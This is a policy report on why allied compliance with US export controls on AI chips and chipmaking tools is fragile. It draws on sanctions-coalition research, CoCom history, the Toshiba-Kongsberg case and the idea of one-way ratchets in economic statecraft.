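# Why allied compliance with export controls is fragile: one-way ratchets in economic statecraft

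## Export controls on AI chips and why they depend on other countries

An export control forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep China from buying the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. American firms design most of these chips, but companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany provide much of the machinery, memory and factory capacity needed to make them. The policy therefore needs matching restrictions from friendly governments. In this report, the partner states are these governments, whether or not they are treaty allies, and the leading state is the United States, which proposes the restrictions and asks others to match them.

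Partners have cooperated, but often later and less fully than Washington wanted. One explanation is that the bargain is lopsided, because a partner's restrictions tend only to tighten while the United States stays free to relax its own. A rival explanation is that partners have protected their firms' sales at the expense of American competitors and act when Washington presses them.

### How a control works

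The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs US export controls on "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products with military uses. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, distinguish four kinds of American control in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. A control list describes products by technical specification, and an exporter needs a licence to send a listed product to certain destinations. An end-user list names restricted buyers. The American list, called the Entity List, includes the Chinese technology firm Huawei. It grew from fewer than 1,000 entries in 2019 to roughly 3,300 in March 2025, according to Mariani's *Export Controls Beyond Security*. An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the product, so even an unlisted part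 may need a licence if it is going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. A services control restricts people's work. Since October 2022, an American engineer has needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if all the equipment is foreign.

When an export requires a licence, officials consider the product, the buyer, the destination and the use, and their decision depends heavily on the licensing policy they follow. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows good reason for an exception. When Allen and Goldston wrote, American officials generally applied a presumption of denial to controlled chips bound for China, which made the licence requirement a ban in practice. Because licensing policies differ, two governments with identical control lists can allow very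 different quantities of exports.

### Who makes what

American firms, above all Nvidia, lead the design of AI chips. Nvidia owns no chip factories and relies on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make its leading chips. TSMC builds the circuits in layers on thin silicon discs called wafers. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the main alternatives for making advanced chips.

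The factory repeats the same steps for each layer of the chip. A deposition machine lays down a thin film, a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film. Older advanced lithography machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), while newer ones use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) to print finer features. The Dutch firm ASML makes every EUV machine, with optics from the German company Zeiss. ASML also leads in DUV, where it competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan. The large suppliers of etching and deposition machines are Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The manufacturer then packages the finished processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. The leading makers of that memory are SK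 Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States.

A chokepoint is a product that only a few suppliers can make and that the target cannot soon replace. EUV lithography is the clearest example, because ASML has 100 percent of the market and the Dutch government can therefore cut off supply by itself. Etching and deposition machines, by contrast, are made by both American and Japanese firms. If Washington forbids Applied Materials to sell a machine but Tokyo lets Tokyo Electron sell a similar one, the Japanese firm may take the order, which is known as backfill. Where the two machines are close substitutes, the American firm loses its customer and the control does little to restrict China. CSIS quotes Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, as saying in December 2024 that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea".

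### How American law applies to a machine built abroad

Besides asking partner countries for help, the United States can regulate their firms directly through extraterritorial controls, which are export rules that a country applies to foreign firms selling foreign-made goods from outside its territory. The United States has two main ways of imposing these controls.

The older way looks at a product's contents. If enough of its value consists of controlled American parts or software, meaning items that would themselves need a licence to go from the United States to the same destination, the whole product falls under American rules. The cut-off is the de minimis threshold. BIS's *Part 734*, the regulation that fixes the reach of American controls, sets it at 25 percent for most destinations, China included, and at 10 percent for a few such as Iran and North Korea. BIS prescribes the arithmetic:

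American share (%) = (value of controlled American content ÷ value of the foreign product) × 100

A product at or below the threshold stays outside the rules, unless some other provision applies.

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) supplies many of those other provisions, and it applies based on how a product was made. BIS claims authority over a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The rule has no minimum percentage of American content, so a company can use no American parts and still need an American licence (Hamamoto, 2026, *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained*). It has many variants (Hamamoto counted eleven in October 2026), each limited to particular products, destinations or buyers.

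Suppose a South Korean firm builds a deposition machine, of an advanced type that BIS controls, and sells it to a Chinese chip factory for $10 million. If the machine contains $1.5 million of controlled American parts, their share is 15 percent, and under the ordinary 25 percent threshold American rules would not cover the sale. With $3 million of such parts, the share would be 30 percent and the rules would apply.

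Now suppose the machine's control unit contains a single chip made in Taiwan. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the FDPR to chipmaking tools that contain a chip from a factory using American-derived equipment. BIS found such equipment so widespread that it presumes every chip has passed through at least one American tool, and an exporter who thinks otherwise has to resolve the question before shipping. The Korean machine is therefore subject to American rules if the seller knows or has reason to know that it is going to China. A controlled American-made chip would also make the machine subject to American rules, because BIS removed the de minimis threshold for these machines when they contain one.

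Some machines subject to American rules can be shipped without an American licence, and this exemption matters most for relations with partners. It applies if the firm shipping the machines is located in one of 33 listed countries, or in a country with equivalent controls, and has no parent company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS put Japan and the Netherlands on the list in December 2024, but left off South Korea and Taiwan. The Korean seller must therefore apply to Washington for a licence unless Seoul adopts equivalent controls. A Japanese firm shipping the same machine from Japan is subject only to Tokyo's licensing rules under this provision. If it ships from a subsidiary in Malaysia, the exemption may no longer apply, since Malaysia is not on the list either.

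### The American rules in late 2026

The chipmaking-tool controls of October 2022, which BIS widened in 2023 and again in December 2024, are still in force. BIS also still requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to China. It has changed how it handles applications, but not the legal reach of the rules. On 15 January 2026, as Hamamoto records, it moved Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

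The newest control, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers remote use. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully use chips in a foreign data centre even if it could not have imported them. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre providing such companies with computing power above a set threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for American-headquartered buyers, and formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that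 BIS had never enforced. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the FDPR for advanced chips. The controls now depend on the cooperation of countries that host chips as well as those that make chips and chipmaking tools.

Congress may add more controls. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, July 2026) reported a move to put three export-control measures aimed at China into the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by 4 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach three chip bills to the defence bill. One would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a step above the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress is also considering the MATCH Act, which would give partners 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking tools.

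### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for present policy, describes it as an informal "gentlemen's agreement." It never became a treaty, because several governments preferred not to advertise that they discriminated against Soviet trade. Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate common lists of forbidden technology, from computers to metalworking machinery, and each government then applied the lists through its own law. Decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block a change to the lists or another member's request to sell a listed item as an exception.

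The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, is much looser. It also keeps a common list of arms and dual-use goods, but each of its 42 members decides for itself whether to approve a sale. Its founding document rules out measures directed against any state or group of states. Its members include Russia but not China. Every member must agree before an item is added, which according to CSIS can take up to three years even when conditions are favourable. Since Russia has obstructed updates to the list, Wassenaar has no realistic chance of adopting a rule aimed at Chinese chip factories. The United States has instead had to seek agreement with one or a few governments at a time, each acting under its own national law.

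### What partners' laws allow

Those national laws are narrower than American law, but Allen and Goldston found that all the partners they surveyed could place advanced chips and chipmaking tools on a national control list without waiting for agreement under Wassenaar. European Union (EU) member states can do so under Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, on grounds of public security or human rights. The Netherlands relied on that article for its 2023 rule on chipmaking tools, and Japan used a 1949 foreign-trade law for its own.

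No partner has a meaningful equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule (FDPR). EU governments have no end-user list in their export-control law and must use sanctions to block a particular company. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can restrict named buyers, but more narrowly than the United States can. Japan's list, for example, covers only buyers connected with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Partners also control services only when they support work on weapons of mass destruction and, unlike the United States, do not count advanced chipmaking as such work. South Korea and Taiwan partly make up for this with separate laws on protecting industrial technology and on dealings with China.

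A control list alone can miss goods that a country's firms make abroad. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS, Japanese firms moved production of those chemicals to their subsidiaries in South Korea. Japan had no equivalent of the FDPR to control sales of what they made there.

Missing legal powers are only part of the explanation. The Netherlands and Japan acted in 2023 under laws they already had, and could presumably have acted sooner. Since 2020, China has passed at least five laws to expand its economic-security powers, some closely modeled on American ones. This suggests that a government that badly wants such powers can get them within a few years.

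### What counts as compliance, and as fragility

Partners can comply with export controls to different degrees. At a minimum, a partner adopts a rule. It complies more fully if the rule covers the same products, buyers and uses as the American one, and more fully still if its officials refuse most license applications. The next step is to restrict servicing, because chipmaking machines need spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers for years after the sale. *Hard Then, Harder Now* notes that the second Trump administration pressed Japan and the Netherlands to stop Tokyo Electron and ASML staff from maintaining machines in China. The fullest compliance also includes inspecting shipments, investigating diversion and punishing firms that break the rules.

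Cooperation is fragile, as the term is used here, when a partner complies slowly or only partly, or is liable to backslide. One sign that outsiders can observe is delay. Japan and the Netherlands announced their tool controls in March 2023 and began enforcing them in July and September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment that June and July, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of the machines came from those two countries. Another sign is that a partner's controls are narrower than American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former senior US export-control official, told the Senate in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese companies would still be able to sell China items and services that their American competitors could not. Lenient licensing is harder to see because governments rarely publish their decisions, but a stated policy can indicate it. Reuters reported in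 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial. Weak enforcement is often discovered late. American analysts learned only in 1987, from unusually quiet Soviet submarine propellers, that the Japanese firm Toshiba and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery in breach of CoCom's rules. The clearest sign is withdrawal, when a partner repeals a control or stops applying it.

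Each of these signs could have more than one cause. A government may delay because it is reluctant or because drafting a regulation takes time, and any control announced in advance encourages buyers to stockpile. Allen and Goldston leave open whether the Dutch and Japanese governments hesitated because of poor American diplomacy or because they lacked political will.

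## When partner states accept coordinated restrictions

When Washington asks a friendly government to match a restriction, that government can agree, refuse, or agree to part of the request. It usually has reasons on both sides. Keeping a technology from a rival's armed forces may make the country safer, but its companies lose customers and the rival may hit back. As an inequality, a partner joins if

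security gain + side payments + avoided punishment ≥ lost sales + expected retaliation + lost control over its own policy

No government has figures for all six terms, and some have no obvious monetary value. The inequality still shows which changes should make a partner more or less willing to accept restrictions, and it can be checked against past cases.

### What a partner weighs

The security gain is the benefit a partner expects, in its own judgement, if the target has to do without the goods. Two governments can agree on what a chip would do for Chinese weapons but disagree about how likely they are to face those weapons. The gain also depends on how easily the target can evade the control.

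Side payments are what the leading state gives in return for cooperation, such as aid, market access or relief from other rules. They were very large when CoCom began. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compared American aid to Western Europe with Western Europe's trade with the Soviet bloc. In 1949 the aid came to almost $6.3 billion and the trade to about $1.8 billion, so a government that risked the aid to protect the trade would have had more to lose than to protect. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and trade had grown to about $2.5 billion.

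A partner can avoid punishment by joining the restrictions. In the Battle Act, Congress threatened to end aid to countries that shipped restricted goods to communist states, but no president ever carried out the threat. The law let the president continue aid if stopping it would clearly harm American security, and he could cite an exception granted by CoCom as grounds. The 1979 study attributes the lack of aid cutoffs to American policy decisions, so it does not show how far the allies complied.

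When a partner state restricts exports of a machine, its firms lose sales of the machine and of the spare parts and servicing that would have followed. New customers can make up some of the loss. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, pointed out that American, Japanese and European subsidies for chip factories would create orders for the same toolmakers that were losing Chinese business.

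Expected retaliation is the damage the target could do, multiplied by the chance that it will. A partner can sometimes lower that chance by blaming Washington for the restriction. Bown accepts that this can help but doubts that the advantage lasts in a democracy, because leaders must eventually convince voters that the policy serves their own country's security.

The last term, lost control over policy, is the hardest to judge. A government that has joined cannot reopen trade with the target, or offer to reopen it in a negotiation, without upsetting its partners. How much that matters depends on what the leading state asks for later, which nobody knows when the government joins.

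Small states close to the target bear a disproportionate share of these costs, according to Economic Policy's *The value of coalitions*, which summarises trade simulations of sanctions on Iran and Russia. To even out the losses from the Russia sanctions, coalition members would have to transfer $4.9 billion among themselves, with the United States paying the most. That is a small sum for a group of rich countries, but the simulations cover only economic losses. A partner that fears retaliation or resents American direction would want more compensation.

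### Why each choice depends on the others

Backfill reduces the security gain. Suppose that a complete embargo is worth 10 to a partner and that joining costs it 6, with no side payments or threats involved. If firms elsewhere replace a fraction f of the forbidden sales, the embargo is worth only 10(1 − f). The partner joins if

10(1 − f) ≥ 6, which means f ≤ 0.4

The partner state will tolerate leakage of up to 40 percent. A side payment worth 2 would raise that limit to 60 percent, and a credible threat of retaliation that added 2 to the state's costs would lower it to 20 percent.

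Suppose three partners each value a complete embargo at 10 but face costs of 6, 8 and 9, so they will tolerate leaks of up to 40, 20 and 10 percent respectively. If a supplier outside the coalition replaces 5 percent of the forbidden sales, all three stay. If it replaces 15 percent, the partner with costs of 9 leaves. If each departing partner's firms then supply another 15 percent, the leak rises to 30 percent, which drives out the partner with costs of 8, and then to 45 percent, which drives out the last one. In this example, an increase in outside supply from 5 to 15 percent is enough to end the coalition.

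After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter stopped most American grain sales to the Soviet Union. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, recounts how Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community met eight days later and promised not to exploit the embargo. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price. Argentina dropped out, and in April 1980 it signed a five-year supply deal. Australia and Canada then increased their own sales. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office. Grain from one supplier is easy to replace because many countries grow it and one shipment is much like another, whereas a chokepoint product such as an EUV machine is hard to replace.

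The arithmetic above assumes that the embargo is worthless to a partner unless that partner joins. This is roughly right for the Netherlands and EUV machines, where one government controls the entire supply, but wrong for a partner with a small share of the market. If the embargo would be worth 9 to such a country without its participation and 10 with it, joining adds 1 and still costs 6. The country does better to stay out while others restrict their exports, but if every small supplier reasons that way, the embargo fails. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

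A partner also gains more from staying out of the restrictions as more of its competitors comply with them. In the simplest textbook model of two identical firms that choose how much to sell, a firm's profit rises to 2.25 times its earlier level when its rival leaves the market. Compliance by others therefore makes the embargo more worthwhile to a partner, but it also makes breaking the embargo more profitable. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, which came from a panel that reviewed CoCom in the 1980s, warned that a country might choose to remain "an island of unrestricted trading activity". The panel thought that only strict controls on exports to that country could prevent this.

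### What research on sanctions coalitions found

Political scientists have studied this problem mostly through economic sanctions, which aim to change a target's behaviour, whereas export controls aim to deny it goods or technology. The difference matters for some of the findings, but in both cases a leading state has to recruit others whose firms would profit from staying out.

In *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (1993), Lisa Martin studied 99 cases of sanctions imposed after 1945. She argues that the leading state has to link the sanctions to something else its partners care about, through threats or side payments, and that partners respond only if they believe it will follow through. It can make itself credible by adopting measures that are visibly costly to itself or by committing itself through an international institution. Backing down would then embarrass it at home and abroad,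 a penalty known as an audience cost. Martin graded cooperation on a four-step scale and found that higher cost to the leading state was associated with higher cooperation. She also found signs that participation by some countries made participation by others more likely.

Her results have limits, several of which she acknowledges. The number of countries joining was very hard to predict, and the margin of error extended down to a single country. The data include only sanctions that were imposed, so they omit every case in which no country was willing to lead. A grave threat could also lead the United States to accept heavy costs and independently persuade its allies to join, in which case the costs would not be the reason they joined. For export controls, her results suggest that American firms' sacrifices help make requests to partners credible.

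At least four studies before Drezner's had found that cooperation was lowest in the cases where sanctions succeeded, although analysts had long assumed that sanctions need broad support. Drezner considered three possible explanations. Governments may seek allies only in the hardest disputes, where the target would never have given way. Coalition members may be able to agree only on a rigid demand and then be unable to compromise. Or the coalition may form and later fall apart because members do not keep their promises.

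To distinguish between these explanations, he used a standard collection of sanctions cases from 1914 to 1990. When he measured success, he left out cases that ended in regular military force. Of 110 cases, 61 involved no cooperation with the leading state and only 10 involved significant cooperation. He found little support for either bargaining explanation. For instance, territorial disputes and hostile relations between the two sides did not predict more cooperation.

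The evidence for broken promises was stronger. Drezner estimated how the size of the target's concessions changed with each step up a similar four-step cooperation scale. Without the backing of an international organisation, the coefficient was −0.594, meaning that broader coalitions won smaller concessions. With such backing, it was 0.321 (−0.594 plus 0.915 for the backing), so broader coalitions won larger ones. His explanation is that a target waits for an improvised coalition to collapse. An international organisation makes waiting less attractive because it can reassure each member that the others are standing firm, pay those who waver, and help leaders resist exporters at home.

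He also checked whether smuggling by private firms was to blame. If so, large coalitions without institutional backing should have done the target little economic damage. But the damage rose from about 1 percent of national income with no cooperation to 3.3 percent with significant cooperation, close to the 3.7 percent in cases where an organisation was involved. This suggested that the main weakness was governments changing their minds.

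The estimates rest on few cases, with only 24 episodes in which an international organisation backed the sanctions. In 2009 Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan, using a much larger collection of 888 threatened and imposed sanctions, found that multilateral sanctions succeed more often than unilateral ones. Drezner's claim that an improvised coalition is worse than none is therefore doubtful. His account of how coalitions decay is more convincing, and it applies directly to export controls, because a partner that resumes sales supplies the goods the control was meant to deny.

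CoCom is the longest test of that account. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by Michael Mastanduno and Jennifer Lind, draws on Mastanduno's *Economic Containment*, the standard history of the committee. It finds that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, after members had settled on a narrow embargo of militarily significant goods. During those years Washington generally deferred to its partners on how much to restrict and negotiated with them about enforcement. Cooperation suffered when American officials tried to use the controls for broader aims, such as weakening the Soviet economy or punishing Moscow for putting dissidents on trial. It also suffered during the détente of the 1970s, when members sought thousands of exceptions.

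The allies appear to have stayed in CoCom for four decades mainly because they shared a security gain large enough to outweigh a good deal of irritation. American aid may have persuaded them to join, but it cannot explain why they stayed. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1979 that Washington's financial leverage had vanished, but that Europeans and Japanese still thought CoCom useful. The National Academies panel found frequent disputes over the scope and method of controls, but no serious disagreement with the principle that Soviet acquisition of advanced technology was a military danger.

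### Cold War conditions and present ones

Lind and Mastanduno ask whether the United States can expect the same from its partners against China. They judge one condition to be as favourable as before, since the United States and its closest partners still hold most of the advanced technology. They judge three others to be worse.

Whether partner states accept coordinated restrictions depends partly on how they perceive the threat. CoCom's members belonged to alliances formed against the Soviet Union, and crises over Berlin and Cuba reminded them of the danger of war. Today's chip-supplying countries differ widely in how they see China. Japan has a territorial dispute with China and has moved closer to Washington. South Korea and Taiwan worry about provoking Beijing and being drawn into a war between the United States and China. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct Chinese military threat,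 and European concern about China comes largely from its support for Russia.

Trade with the target has changed even more. The Warsaw Pact countries accounted for at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, while China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The chairman of SK Hynix, the Korean memory chip maker, said of losing the Chinese market, "We won't be able to recover."

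Total trade with China is a crude measure of what a narrow control costs a country. A ban on one class of lithography machine does not restrict German car exports or Korean cosmetics. Most of a country's trade with China matters to its decision because Beijing could retaliate against any of it. Lind and Mastanduno list some of the ways it could do this. China supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and has repeatedly restricted exports of such minerals in response to American controls. It can also penalise individual firms or withhold approval for their mergers. It has warned South Korean companies that they may lose access to its rare earths if they use them in equipment for American military contractors. In Germany, fear of retaliation is the main argument against a tougher policy. The Soviet Union sold mainly raw materials and energy, so it had far fewer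 ways to hurt Western manufacturers.

China used some of these tools against Japan in 2026. On 24 February, its commerce ministry announced measures against 40 Japanese firms, withholding dual-use materials from some and scrutinising others more closely, according to The SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse*. Leaders of the G7 and the Quad (the United States, Japan, Australia and India) issued statements of concern. Beijing said it was acting against Japan's military build-up, so the episode is not clearly punishment for chip controls. But other governments considering an American request could see that Japan's allies did not retaliate on its behalf.

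The same article, an opinion piece in a university newspaper, adds the ability of the United States to compensate partners as a condition, which Lind and Mastanduno do not count separately. That ability has declined as the American share of world output has fallen from nearly 40 percent in 1960 to less than 26 percent now. The United States still makes some side payments. The Biden administration, for instance, gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC waivers that let them keep supplying their own factories in China with restricted equipment below the most advanced level. These waivers cost the American treasury nothing, but they weaken the control.

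The remaining difference is that CoCom's decisions applied to all members at the same time, whereas American officials now negotiate with one government after another. China can stockpile in the meantime, as it did in 2023, and no partner can be sure what the others will do.

Drezner's evidence suggests that the remedy would be a new institution. Kevin Wolf, the former export-control official, and the researcher Emily Weinstein have proposed one, arguing that the coordinated response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed that it was possible. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it. Even in 1949, when the threat was greater and much less trade was at stake, CoCom stayed informal because the partners were reluctant to take sides. A formal body aimed at China would force today's partners to choose sides in public, and some, perhaps South Korea, would decline. The two positions are partly compatible.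 An institution may well strengthen the commitment of governments that have already decided to join, but if membership itself provokes China, founding one makes joining riskier. Secrecy gave CoCom's members the benefit without the added risk, but it would be difficult to repeat with rules that companies have to read and obey.

### The coalition against Russia

The coalition that Wolf and Weinstein had in mind formed very quickly. Bown records that the United States and 37 other governments restricted high-technology exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The security gain was clear for most of the 37 because they were European and Russia had started a large war in Europe.

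Washington also gave partners an incentive to adopt controls of their own. On 24 February, the day of the invasion, BIS extended the FDPR to a broad range of foreign-made goods bound for Russia, but exempted exports from countries that had committed to substantially similar controls. The first list of exempt countries covered the 27 members of the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. Firms in those countries dealt with their own licensing offices instead of having to apply to Washington, as firms elsewhere did.

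For goods the American rule covers, this exemption changes two terms in the inequality. A partner's firms lose the Russian sale whether or not their government joins, so lost sales are no longer a reason to stay out. Joining also returns licensing decisions to national officials, so the desire to control policy, normally a reason to stay out, becomes a reason to join.

South Korea's behaviour suggests that the exemption from American licensing mattered. Seoul condemned the invasion and said it would support international sanctions, but it was slow to commit to its own controls, and BIS left it off the first list of exempt countries. Korean electronics and car makers faced having to seek American licences for goods made in Korea. On 28 February the government announced that it would block exports of strategic items to Russia. After talks in Washington, the United States agreed in early March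 to exempt South Korea. Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and Liechtenstein were added in April, bringing the number of exempt countries to 37.

The danger that Russia posed to South Korea had barely changed in those few days, but the disadvantages of staying off the list had become obvious. This suggests that Seoul joined because of the exemption, although it also saw nearly every other rich democracy joining and might have done the same anyway. The European governments' decisions provide little evidence about the exemption's effect, because those governments had their own reasons to act and had been preparing sanctions before the invasion.

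BIS's similar exemption for chipmaking tools left out South Korea in December 2024, but Seoul responded differently. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Korean firms cut their exports of advanced chips to China to comply with American rules, while their government passed no such controls itself. A straightforward reason is that China is South Korea's largest trading partner and has shown that it will retaliate, whereas Russia was a modest customer for Korean industry. Korean companies that obey American law can also tell Beijing that they had no choice, an excuse that would not cover controls Seoul wrote itself. The waivers for Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories gave Seoul even less reason to seek an exemption.

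### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Firms may violate export restrictions that their government has accepted. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, and Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, sold machinery that went to a Leningrad shipyard, although Japan and Norway were both CoCom members.

According to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*, Toshiba Machine agreed in April 1981 to supply four computer-controlled milling machines for $17.4 million. Each machine stood two storeys high and could cut along nine axes at once and shape a propeller 30 feet across. The company told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model, which CoCom's rules allowed, for a civilian electricity project. Kongsberg provided the numerical controllers that guided the machines.

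Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet approaches. Lind and Mastanduno, citing Mastanduno's history, write that it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment in breach of the rules. This is the backfill problem at the level of a single company. If the shipyard was going to get its machines from France anyway, Toshiba would have lost the order by refusing, without making Japan any safer.

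Some of the company's employees told investigators that other countries were also breaking the rules, as The Christian Science Monitor reported. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but their claim was specific. They said that on a visit to the shipyard they had seen a machine built by Forest Line, a French company, cutting a sharply twisted propeller of the kind that suits quiet submarines. French authorities later arrested four people, including Forest Line's president, over a case that American intelligence had brought to their attention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probing Illegal Exports to Soviet Union*. The French government defended the sale by saying that the machines were only slightly above CoCom's limits and that CoCom "did not work very well".

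The breaches were widespread, and each firm that sold gave the next less reason to hold back. The Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* reported that Norwegian police had found that a Kongsberg subsidiary sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices through other countries between 1974 and 1984. Bown adds that Kongsberg had worked with toolmakers in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain since the early 1970s, and that investigations in those countries uncovered further offences.

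This is compatible with Drezner's finding that private evasion did little to weaken sanctions. He measured economic damage to the target as a share of its national income, which a few smuggled machines hardly affect, but four machines can be enough to make a technology control fail. The damage from the Toshiba sale is still uncertain. American officials at first blamed it for the quieter submarines but later gave conflicting accounts of whether the propellers had improved before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

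The expected punishment did little to deter anyone either. A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine about $15,000 over a $17.4 million contract, and Japan's trade ministry barred the company from trading with CoCom-restricted countries for a year. Members of Congress wanted far harsher penalties, and some smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol in July 1987. By one estimate, the United States would need $8 billion to restore its ability to track Soviet submarines.

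In 1988 Congress gave the government power to penalise foreign companies for future breaches of CoCom's rules, by banning imports of their products or suing them for the military cost of the damage. Heavier penalties discourage firms from selling forbidden products. But CoCom needed every member's agreement to add a product to its list, and Bown points out that the more severely Washington would punish a breach, the less willing an ally would be to agree.

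## What a one-way ratchet is and how it changes a partner's choice

In export controls, a one-way ratchet is an arrangement in which a partner can tighten its restrictions but cannot, in practice, loosen them, while the leading state can do both. The term comes from a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn in only one direction. The idea offers a way to put a value on the control over policy that a partner gives up by joining.

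### Three patterns under one name

The list ratchet is the tendency of the set of controlled goods and buyers to grow over time. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports that the United States added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to its Entity List of restricted buyers from 2014 to 2018, and 50 a year from 2019 to 2022. It added 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024.

In a demand ratchet, accepting one request becomes the starting point for a larger one. For example, a government might agree to stop selling a new machine, only for Washington to ask it to also stop selling the older model and stop repairing the machines it has already delivered.

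Unequal discretion is the leading state's freedom to license exports by its own firms or loosen the controls on them, while expecting partners to keep their controls in place. CSIS reports that allies fear being left with the costs of a shared control if Washington reverses course.

These patterns can occur separately. The United States could add hundreds of buyers to its own list without asking anything of the Netherlands. It could also ask the Dutch for more without changing its list, or license its own firms' sales without changing either its list or what it asks of the Dutch.

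### Updating, loopholes and slippery slopes

A control list can grow without ratcheting. Chip controls use technical thresholds, and technology keeps moving past them. If regulators raise a threshold in step with the industry, the control keeps covering the same small group of products at the frontier, even though the list names new products every year. If they leave it alone, the control reaches more and more ordinary goods without anyone deciding that it should. Triolo points out in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the October 2022 rules defined advanced processors as those made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. Smaller numbers denote newer generations of manufacturing, and the leading factories had already reached 7 and 5. A fair test of ratcheting is whether the distance between the frontier and the oldest controlled product keeps growing, regardless of the list's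 length.

Closing a loophole restores a rule's intended coverage. When Nvidia modified its chips to stay just inside the 2022 limits, BIS rewrote them in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20 chip to fit the new limits, and in April 2025 BIS required licences for that too. By then, according to Triolo, officials had realised that the H20 was well suited to inference (running a finished AI model), whereas the 2022 controls had been aimed at training new models. The 2023 change closed a loophole, while the 2025 change came closer to widening the policy's purpose. Other cases are harder to classify. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, mentions guidance of May 2026 on exports to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. BIS considered this a clarification, but it may have looked like a new rule to a supplier that had been selling to such companies.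 A partner's firms lose the same sale whether a change closes a loophole or widens the policy, so the distinction matters mainly for whether the partner got what it had agreed to.

A slippery-slope argument is a prediction that one step will lead to others. CSIS describes critics who expected American controls to keep expanding as China's technology improved, as Washington's goals widened, or as each side responded to the other's measures. Any of these could produce a list ratchet, but none is a demand ratchet, which exists only if the partner's own acceptance makes the next request more likely.

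The leading state exercises unequal discretion when it relaxes a control for its own exporters but still expects other states to refuse the same customers. If it relaxes the control for everyone because the product has become commonplace, it is updating the control list.

### The ratchet effect in economics

Economists found a similar problem in Soviet-style planning. A ministry sets a factory an output target, pays a bonus for exceeding it, and bases next year's target partly on this year's output. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called this almost universal in economic planning and worked out how it affects a manager, who earns more by producing more this year but then faces a harder target.

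A simple case shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the bonus is $1 for each unit above target, and the ministry moves the target each year half of the way towards actual output. One extra unit this year earns $1. It also raises next year's target by half a unit, the following year's by a quarter, and so on, and each increase takes something from a later bonus. In general,

net reward for one extra unit = bonus × r ÷ (r + λ)

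where r is the rate at which the manager discounts the future and λ is the share of the gap that the ministry closes each year. With r at 10 percent and λ at one half, the extra unit is really worth about 17 cents. A manager who has to work hard for it will probably not bother.

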